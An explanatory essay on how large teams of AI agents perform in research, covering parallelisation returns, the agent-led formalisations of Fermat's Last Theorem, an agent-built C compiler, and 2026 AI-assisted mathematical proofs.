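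Naam gives one figure for research output itself. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Taken at face value, this implies an exponent of about 0.1. However, experiments need chips, so a laboratory can't run more experiments just because its agents have more ideas. The extra tokens may also have gone into choosing better experiments or writing better code, which a count of experiments wouldn't show.

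An operator with a billion agents would sensibly split them into smaller teams rather than put them all on one. Ten million teams of 100 could work on different problems, and if the problems were independent, total output would grow in proportion to the number of teams. The returns would then depend on how many useful problems there are and how many experiments the available chips can run. *AutoScientists* recommends using only as many agents as are needed to keep the chips for experiments busy.

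Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, identifies two major obstacles to faster AI self-improvement: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model takes time. The paper still concludes that self-improvement would probably accelerate, because AI software has been improving faster than research effort has grown. Suppose software efficiency doubles every year while research effort rises by half. Once AI does the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Keeping up the pace requires only 50 per cent more, so the next doubling takes less than a year.

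A λ below 1 doesn't by itself defeat this argument, because the argument compares the actual historical growth of research effort with the actual growth of software efficiency. That comparison already includes whatever effort human researchers wasted by working in parallel. If AI agents waste about as much as people do, as Ord's estimate suggests, the conclusion can still hold. It would fail if agents wasted much more, which may well happen in a sudden expansion, since human research effort grew gradually and researchers had years to find new directions.

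A billion agents would also be expensive. In the second Fermat run, which took a little over a day, each of the thousand agents used about $80 worth of output tokens at list price. At that rate, a billion agents would cost about $80 billion. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the cost would be below $40 million after three years. The amount of work available for agents is therefore likely to become a tighter limit than the number of agents.

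Coordination may improve as well. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to divide and combine work as a technology. At any moment, this technology limits how much research effort a project can use, and any effort beyond that is wasted. Better agent teams raise that limit. On this view, a flat curve for today's teams shows the current limit, and a project could use more agents after someone invents a better way to organise them.

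The most direct evidence about AI research comes from the evaluation group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI causes a majority, perhaps about 80 per cent, of the current acceleration in the company's progress. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up in late 2025. But the estimate relies on an internal measure of ability and on data that outsiders can't check. It also covers every way AI helps, from better models to larger teams, so it is evidence that AI speeds up research today but doesn't show how much another thousand agents would add.

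## How do large AI teams compare with human organisations on whole projects?

Most controlled experiments on AI teams last a few hours, but people usually judge organisations by whole projects, which can take months or years. In 2026, AI companies began giving projects of that size to teams of agents. The best-documented case is the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which agents at Anthropic completed twice. A funded human team was already working on the same theorem, so the comparison is unusually direct.

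### The human project

Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in a margin around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. His proof is 129 pages long and depends on a large body of earlier work.

Formalising a proof in a language such as Lean means writing out even the steps that mathematicians consider obvious. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, then checks the logic for gaps (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). A formalisation can build only on results that are already in Lean. Most of these are in Mathlib, a shared library, which lacked much of the mathematics that Wiles used.

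Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalise the theorem since 2024. He has a grant of £1 million over five years, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In the talk *On the ingredients for Fermat*, he promised only to reduce the theorem in that time to results that mathematicians knew in the 1980s. He and several collaborators spent most of 2025 on one of those results, according to another of his talks, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*. The project didn't strictly need this work, but he wanted the objects involved to be in Mathlib.

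Five years is not unusual for such work. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers took about 18 months to formalise a difficult theorem by Peter Scholze.

### Dozens of agents and a shared graph

In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents attempt the whole proof. The early runs failed. The agents made some progress, but Anthropic reports that they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, reports that the agents also duplicated work.

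The agents succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng of Anthropic and collaborators at Columbia had designed. Its central feature is a dependency graph, a map of which statements rely on which others. The work went roughly like this:

1. An agent posts a statement that the project needs. Other agents usually check that it is true as written before anyone tries to prove it.
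2. If the statement is too hard to prove directly, an agent splits it into smaller statements and proves that it follows from them.
3. Agents look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, and try to prove them.
4. When Lean accepts the last missing piece, the platform marks everything that was waiting for it as proved, all the way up to the final theorem.

The graph gave the team a memory that didn't depend on any agent's context window. An agent could pick a statement and prove it without knowing much about the rest of the project. It didn't have to ask another agent what the statement meant, because a statement in Lean has exactly one meaning. Company departments rarely have such a precise way to tell each other what they need.

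The platform is the most likely reason the agents eventually succeeded, because it dealt directly with the problem that had stopped them. But the successful run also used new software to manage the agents, and about 7 per cent of the finished proof (excluding boilerplate) came from the failed attempts. The Next Web's conclusion that the platform was the only difference between failure and success therefore goes further than Anthropic's account.

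The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* shows how poorly the agents predicted their own speed. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by the mathematician Barry Mazur. They finished it that evening. On day 10, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step that the team had expected to take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written earlier contained the hard part.

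Agents also caught one another's mistakes. On the last morning, one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma, and that another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case the first had only argued about. They found the error before anyone had tried to prove the lemma. Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, but here the agents could settle a disagreement by calculation.

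The agents finished after 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. The proof contains 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many lines as Mathlib. Anthropic then recompiled all of it outside the platform and checked it with two independent tools.

A few days after the announcement, the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug in Lean that made it accept a very short bogus proof of the same theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) lists all stable versions up to 4.33.1 as affected. The best protection is a second checker with different code, because the same bug is unlikely to be in both. One of Anthropic's two tools, nanoda, is a separately written version of Lean's kernel. Buzzard also checked for cheating by having an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the hundred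 or so that it found and thought a hack extremely unlikely.

### How much of it was human work?

The only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. Peng occasionally set priorities, with instructions as short as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

But the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another human formalisation. According to a passage from Buzzard's blog quoted on Hacker News, the agents' main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. The other human formalisation had already covered the smaller exponents.

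Buzzard thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure that Wiles's proof was correct. He was much more impressed by what it means for formalisation. If agents can formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, he expects mathematicians to start formalising new research as they produce it. He congratulated Anthropic in *FLT*, a post on his blog Xena, and noted that Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left to formalise on a well-known list of 100 theorems.

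He also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant. The run used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, which costs $50 per million output tokens according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At that price, the run's 6 billion tokens would cost $300,000, or about a quarter of the grant. This excludes input tokens, salaries and failed attempts, but Anthropic pays less than list price to run its own model. The total cost was probably of the same order as the grant or lower, and the work took far less time.

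The two teams weren't trying to produce quite the same thing, though. Buzzard's team is writing a library for other people to read and extend, and a person reviews every change. The agents produced a complete proof that is hard to reuse. When Anthropic asked Claude to compare the two projects, it reported these defects in its own:

- About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file.
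- One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.
- Moving to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19 per cent of the proof files individually.

Much of this duplication is coordination overhead, in the form of repeated work and later maintenance instead of meetings. Proving a small lemma again can be easier than finding someone else's version, so duplication made sense for a team in a hurry with very cheap labour, but it makes less sense for a library people will maintain for decades. Mathlib couldn't take the proof anyway. Buzzard, who helps maintain it, says it doesn't accept AI reviews and already has about 3,000 open contributions.

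The AI team clearly outdid the human organisation at producing a complete, checked proof. It finished in 11 days a proof that no human group had completed and that a funded group didn't expect to complete in five years. Buzzard's project remains better at producing mathematics that others can build on, although it has produced far less so far.

### A thousand agents in 28.7 hours

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that agents had formalised the theorem again, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. The lead agent and its 999 helpers started with an empty database. Each agent had its own virtual machine, because earlier runs with 100 agents had overloaded a single shared one. Martin reports that more than half of those runs had to stop or restart when the shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

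Anthropic told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, but didn't say how. According to iXBT, the lead spent the first ten minutes setting up five tables in the database for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. In August, the agents couldn't make progress until people supplied a system like this.

The agents had 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem. After 27 minutes they had proved three. Helpers had judged 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead put those aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten. The ten took about 70 minutes, and the team then went back to the hard ones.

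The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which an agent had earlier estimated had less than a 1 per cent chance of being finished. When little else was left, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the final theorem 18 minutes later.

No human manager could move 750 people to a new problem near the end of a project and expect them to help the same day. Unlike the new programmers Brooks described, the AI helpers didn't need colleagues to teach them, because they could read the plans and notes in the database and already knew the relevant mathematics from training.

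The run was about nine times as fast as the August run, but the two differed in too many ways for the speedup to be strong evidence for large teams.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Starting material | existing human libraries | 60 chosen statements, definitions and 47 proved lemmas from August |
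| Coordination | Prove2Me | database tables designed by the lead |
| Direction | occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 6 billion | 2 billion |
| Output tokens per hour | 23 million | 70 million |
| Output at list price | $300,000 | $80,000 |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

The agents in November had a newer model and a much better starting point. The 47 lemmas saved them some work. The list of statements probably saved them more, because it showed them how to divide the proof, and choosing intermediate goals is one of the hardest parts of a large project.

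The token counts put a rough limit on how much the extra agents contributed. The November team's ninefold gain came from writing a third as much text, about three times as fast. Adding agents doesn't reduce the amount of text a proof needs, so the saving in text must have come from the better model, the better start or the way the agents organised the work. The extra agents can account for at most the roughly threefold increase in writing speed.

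If "dozens" means somewhere between 36 and 90, the November team had 11 to 28 times as many agents. Tripling the rate of writing with that increase in agents corresponds to a parallelisation exponent of about 0.3 to 0.5. This estimate is crude because the amount of text is an imperfect measure of progress and the agents had to wait for Lean to check their work. A clean test would compare 50 agents with 1,000, using the same model and starting material.

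### Other long proofs

Agents have since formalised even longer works. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, had finished it in 24 days. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The nearest human comparison is the odd order theorem, one important part of the classification, which Georges Gonthier and his colleagues took six years to formalise, finishing in 2012.

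Axiom then formalised the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been writing since 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that agents turned the project's 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy in which they found their own tasks, much as the helpers in the second Fermat run did. People contributed more than in the Fermat runs. One of Axiom's Lean experts taught the agents what good mathematical code looks like, and the company had trained its own models for mathematics.

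Formalising a major theorem can take far fewer resources than thousands of agents. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run

In all these formalisations, the agents knew that a proof existed and roughly how it went. OpenAI's agents had neither advantage when they worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under these equations. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the problem in 88 hours.

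That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. If the agents wrote as much per hour as those in the second Fermat run, they produced about 62 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at Anthropic's list price. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since OpenAI used a different model that it hadn't released.

The nearest human comparison is the mathematicians who had worked on the problem without solving it. They weren't a coordinated organisation, and nobody had assigned a team of 10,000 people to it. But it's doubtful that anyone could have divided such a problem among 10,000 mathematicians, and few have the right expertise.

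The Fermat runs partly support the view of OpenAI's Noam Brown that the model deserves nearly all the credit. In August, good agents failed until people gave them a better way to coordinate, so organisation clearly mattered. By November, a newer model could set up its own coordination system in ten minutes. Understanding AI reports that Brown attributes OpenAI's progress in getting agents to cooperate mainly to more general and powerful models. Much of what looks like good organisation may therefore come from the model, which makes it hard to divide the credit between model and organisation.

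### A C compiler

Software teams usually have to rely on tests, which are less reliable than a proof checker because a program can pass every test and still have serious faults.

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) puts the cost at about $20,000 for nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks. The copies produced 100,000 lines of code.

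The team had no manager, and the agents could not message each other. On Anthropic's engineering blog, Carlini explains that each agent usually took on the "next most obvious" problem and locked it in the shared repository so that others would leave it alone. An agent stuck on a bug often kept a list of what it had tried. When a session ended, a new one started automatically. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the working environment, so that the agents could tell whether they were making progress.

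This worked well while there were many separate tests to fix. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one huge task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files in each trial, so that different agents could find bugs in different files.

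The finished compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, along with large programs such as the database Postgres. Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* also lists the compiler's weaknesses. It still needed GCC for some of the work, its code was inefficient by the standards of mature compilers, and new features kept breaking old ones.

By those standards, the AI team is well behind the organisation that makes GCC, a compiler people have been improving since 1987. A closer comparison is the programmer Fabrice Bellard, whose Tiny C Compiler could build a lightly modified Linux kernel in 2004. The AI team therefore did something an exceptional individual can do, but it took two weeks and cost about what a firm might pay an ordinary programmer for a month or two.

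### Cursor's agents and an operating system

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, also tried running agents without a hierarchy. The agents avoided conflicts by making small, safe changes, and none took on the big, complicated tasks or responsibility for the whole project. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in the hospital experiment.

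Cursor then gave agents different roles. A planner decided on the approach and what the team had to deliver, and an executor was responsible for making sure it was delivered. The executor could hand tasks to workers, and a judge provided a further check. Cursor reports that throughput then rose in proportion to the number of workers.

Carlini's team managed without such roles, probably because his tests replaced part of a manager's work. When a test failed, every agent could see that something important was unfinished. Without a good set of tests, somebody has to notice that the product as a whole doesn't work, and Cursor had to give an agent that job.

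Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer tried a much larger software project with Claude Fable 5.2. The model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed the code for a prototype operating system. The system starts on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage, a login screen and an installer.

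This is impressive for eight days, but it is fairer to compare it with the hobby operating systems that individuals and small groups have written over several years than with Windows or Linux. Commercial operating systems have to run on thousands of different machines, resist attackers and keep old programs working. A demonstration on one laptop doesn't test those things.

### Why these projects suited AI teams

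The mathematical projects had an almost perfect verifier in Lean, which keeps bad proofs out of the final result. A thousand agents can therefore contribute without anyone having to trust them. Human organisations spend much of their effort reviewing work, which is a large part of the effort the AI teams avoided. The compiler team relied on tests, which are a weaker check, and its result was correspondingly less reliable.

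Nearly all the projects also relied on detailed human knowledge. Wiles and others had found the proof, and C's designers had specified what a compiler must do. In these cases the AI teams showed that they could carry out a known plan much faster than people. Navier–Stokes is the exception, and whether such proofs contain new ideas is a separate question.

The work also had to divide into parts. The Langlands–Tunnell theorem looked nearly impossible as a single task but manageable as 2,418 smaller ones, whereas 16 agents were stuck on the Linux kernel until a person found a way to divide it. In both Fermat runs, agents split the hard statements themselves, although in November Anthropic gave them the first 60. People had designed Prove2Me, which kept track of the parts in the other run, but in November the lead agent set up its own tables to do this. A team that can both divide its work and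 keep track of it needs less from the organisation that runs it.

It is harder to judge how often AI teams succeed on projects of this size. AI companies mostly announce projects after they have worked, whereas Buzzard announced his goal and budget before he knew how the work would go. The AI cases here are therefore the successes among an unknown number of attempts. Anthropic did disclose its failed Fermat runs, on a theorem that similar agents proved within weeks. A company deciding whether to give its next large project to agents would need to know how many others had tried something similar and given up.

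## Does more computing power produce new ideas or only more search?

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem could follow a proof people had already written, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had to find one. If an AI system can only carry out human plans, it will always depend on people to supply them. To do without them it has to produce something new, which can mean any of the following:

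- A new result answers a question that nobody had answered. Someone who breaks the record for the largest known prime number has a new result, even if the program that found it is decades old.
- A new method solves a problem in a way that nobody had tried. It is often worth more than the result, because it may work on other problems too.
- A new concept changes which questions people ask. Around 1830, Évariste Galois stopped looking for formulas that solve equations and studied the symmetries of their solutions instead. Mathematicians have since rebuilt much of algebra around that idea.

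Search with a verifier can produce new results without new methods or concepts, because the verifier checks only the answer. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture was that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. A single such function that gives the same output for two different inputs refutes it. Anyone can check such an example with algebra, but the example doesn't explain why the conjecture fails. Noahpinion reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, turned to AI for help understanding the solution.

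AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, comes close to pure search. A language model writes variations on a program, a scoring function ranks them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months. The team took a day or two over each, without being experts in many of the fields. AlphaEvolve therefore helped them work faster and in more fields, but it didn't produce results that a good specialist couldn't have reached.

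### How much can search do by itself?

A proof in Lean is a string of tokens, so in principle a computer could find any proof by trying every string. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 tokens. A model that narrowed each choice to two plausible tokens would still leave about 10³⁰¹ strings. If it narrowed each choice to an average of 1.01 tokens, only about 21,000 strings would remain, and a computer could check those in a few hours.

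Nobody finds a long proof by search alone. More inference compute lets a model try more strings, but training determines which strings it tries, and a small improvement in training can save more work than extra hardware could do. Whether this guidance counts as "having ideas" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. A more useful test is whether the finished proof contains a step that experts had missed and can reuse.

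Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus gives some idea of how much elaborate search adds. In the simplest of its four versions, a language model writes proof steps in Lean, which checks them and returns any error messages for use in the next attempt. The full version adds a shared pool of partial proofs, which other models score for plausibility and novelty, and a system trained on olympiad problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that the full version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years.

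The researchers later found that the simplest version could also prove all nine, although it cost more than the full version on the hardest ones. They attribute this success to better language models and the feedback from Lean. The comparison covers only problems the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show how the two would compare on the other 344. Most of those remained out of reach, and the researchers thought problems that need extensive new theory were even further out of reach.

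### Hundreds of problems at once

OpenAI had a much higher success rate a few months later. On 6 October 2026 it published results from an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 open problems. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that the model solved at least 372. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, some of which report significant progress instead of a full solution. On either count, about 9 per cent of the problems led to results that OpenAI thought worth publishing.

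The results took modest computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole exercise took about 12,000 hours, or 32 for each success. OpenAI was also searching, but mostly over problems, and it didn't need thousands of attempts at each one, so most of the credit belongs to the model.

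The release gives less information about the model's limits. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed mainly on those that seemed to need new theory. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. At the time of release, 127 of the solved problems had computer-checked proofs.

A proof can also look more original than it is. Scientific American reports that experts spent days reading a paper of nearly 250 pages on earlier results by OpenAI's Astra model. They found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that nobody had made progress on these problems for at least ten years. A new combination of known ideas is still new, and many human methods are such combinations. But a proof is poor evidence of a new method until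 specialists have compared it with the literature.

### A method that experts had missed

Erdős problem 1196 passes that test. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 10, 15} isn't, because 3 divides 15. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member *n* of such a set is very large, the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the members can't be much more than 1.

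Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture as a doctoral student, had worked on this one for years before OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in 2026. Everyone since Erdős in 1935 had begun by translating the question from analysis into probability, a step so natural that nobody seems to have questioned it. GPT-5.4 Pro skipped that step and used the von Mangoldt function, Λ, which equals log *p* for any positive power of a prime *p* and zero for every other number. Its values at the divisors of *n* add up to log *n*. For example, the divisors of 12 with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, and log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

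The published version of the method works roughly like this:

1. The values of Λ serve as weights for a random walk through the whole numbers. At each step, one of the two numbers divides the other, and the walk always moves in the same direction.
2. Any two numbers on the walk therefore divide one another in the same way. A primitive set contains no such pair, so the walk can meet at most one of its members.
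3. The chances of meeting each member can't add up to more than 1.
4. The weights make the chance of meeting a large number *n* about 1/(*n* log *n*), so the sum of these terms can't be much more than 1 either.

Lichtman compared this to an AI finding a new chess opening that people had overlooked because of their habits and taste. Lichtman, Tao and others have since used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966, to shorten the proof of the conjecture from Lichtman's doctorate, and to settle a revised version of another conjecture that specialists regard as unifying the field. AI models helped with several of these proofs, and people supplied important steps in others.

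Tao thought the AI's proof had revealed a closer link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random walks than anyone had described explicitly before. This link is the closest the case comes to a new concept, but Tao described the AI's part in it as inadvertent. Mathematicians were the ones who recognised other uses for the method the model had found.

In a second case, a model improved on an existing method. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, spent a year working with AI models on a 1965 conjecture about swapping neighbours in a row of objects, some of them identical. Their proof was about 150 pages long. In September 2026, Verhoeff asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start again without seeing that proof. According to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026), the model came up with two new core ideas within a few hours, which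 were to sort the arrangements into regular blocks and then join the blocks. The new proof takes fewer than 30 pages. Verhoeff had tried the same thing in March and got nothing useful, so the newer model is the most likely explanation for the success.

### The proofs of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. This would put a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed that the proof was correct.

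This result is a strong test of novelty because mathematicians had said in advance what they thought a proof would need. In a March 2026 interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Either the proof contains one of these, or they were wrong about what the problem required.

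Nobody can yet say whether more computing power produces new ideas or only more search. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude supplied an essential idea near the end. That sounds more like a new connection than brute force. But Alpöge was choosing the direction, so the proof isn't evidence that Claude would have found it alone. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he doesn't yet understand all the arguments.

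The result also went well beyond the previous one. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see proved in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Keating calls the full proof several orders of magnitude more shocking. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, may also have proved the full hypothesis, but mathematicians are still checking the draft of about 900 pages.

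Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 table, each calculation has more than 6 billion such terms. There is a fast way to work out the determinant without calculating every term, and the proofs establish that there is none for the permanent. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's proof.

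Impossibility proofs of this kind are hard to reach by trying candidates one by one, because they have to rule out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) goes further and argues that AI is creating general mathematical tools, since several of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. Tensors are tables of numbers that can have any number of dimensions. One result in OpenAI's next batch of papers is that the best possible method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables takes about *n*^2.25 steps. For *n* = 10,000, that is about a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the method taught in schools.

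A framework that solves several old problems would be a larger contribution than a new method for one of them, but people had already built part of this one. In 2001, Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed using geometry to attack problems about the permanent. Specialists will get a clearer view of how much the models added as they compare the proofs with that earlier work.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave AI the clearest credit. They wrote that it had generated all the main ideas for a new algorithm, posted on the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, and that they had checked, simplified and clarified those ideas. The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. An existing algorithm already ran in time proportional to the size of the network, but it relied on random choices. The best one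 without random choices was slower by a factor that stays below 5 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm removes that factor. The practical gain is tiny, but specialists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. Researchers have little reason to play down their own part, so their account is good evidence that AI produced a new method.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

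In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that it mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. They compared models before and after this training, and counted a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts was right. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* was in the tens or hundreds.

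For example, a model might solve an easy problem in 20 per cent of attempts and a hard one in 1 per cent before training. If training raises the easy problem to 90 per cent and lowers the hard one to zero, the average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each, it falls from 96 to 50 per cent, because the trained model no longer produces the approach that occasionally solved the hard problem.

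Critics challenged both the measurement and the training. Wen, Liu and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which becomes more likely with hundreds of attempts. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead at every *k*. In the ProRL project, researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original model had failed at, however many attempts it made. Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two in a row. The model could then apply longer chains.

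Yue and colleagues found a real effect in the models they tested, but it isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning. The experiment with invented functions suggests how new abilities can arise, since a model that combines familiar steps in longer chains can find solutions that random attempts almost never reach. All these studies used small or medium-sized models. The proofs of 2026 are stronger evidence that training can take models well beyond what they could do before, though it may still make their answers less varied.

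### Many samples, few ideas

Best-of-*N* depends on the attempts being different. Si, Yang and Hashimoto tested this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) by having a model propose 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. Only about 200 per topic were distinct. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 different ideas is about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 is about 2.7. Repetition therefore lowered the quality of the best idea by nearly a whole standard deviation for the same computing power.

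Using models from several companies may not produce more varied ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Developers train their models on similar text and reward similar answers, which probably explains much of the similarity.

Repetition may do less harm in mathematics. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two companies' proofs of VP ≠ VNP differ in their approach. A failed proof forces a model to try something else, but a metaphor has no wrong answer, so nothing pushes the model to replace the first one it produces. Repetition is likely to do most harm where a model gets no feedback that its idea has failed.

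### Choosing what to work on

People had posed nearly all these problems long before an AI solved them. Deciding which questions are worth asking is a different skill, and there is no verifier to check those decisions.

Si and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to judge research ideas before anyone has tried them. Expert reviewers who saw only written proposals rated an AI's ideas as more novel than those of human specialists. In a follow-up, 43 researchers were each assigned one idea to carry out, from either a person or the AI. Ratings of the AI's ideas then fell much further than ratings of the human ideas.

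Newer models do well when experiments give them feedback. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. The efficiency of new models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

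Models do much worse at judging proposals that nobody has tried. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 per cent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human expert. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

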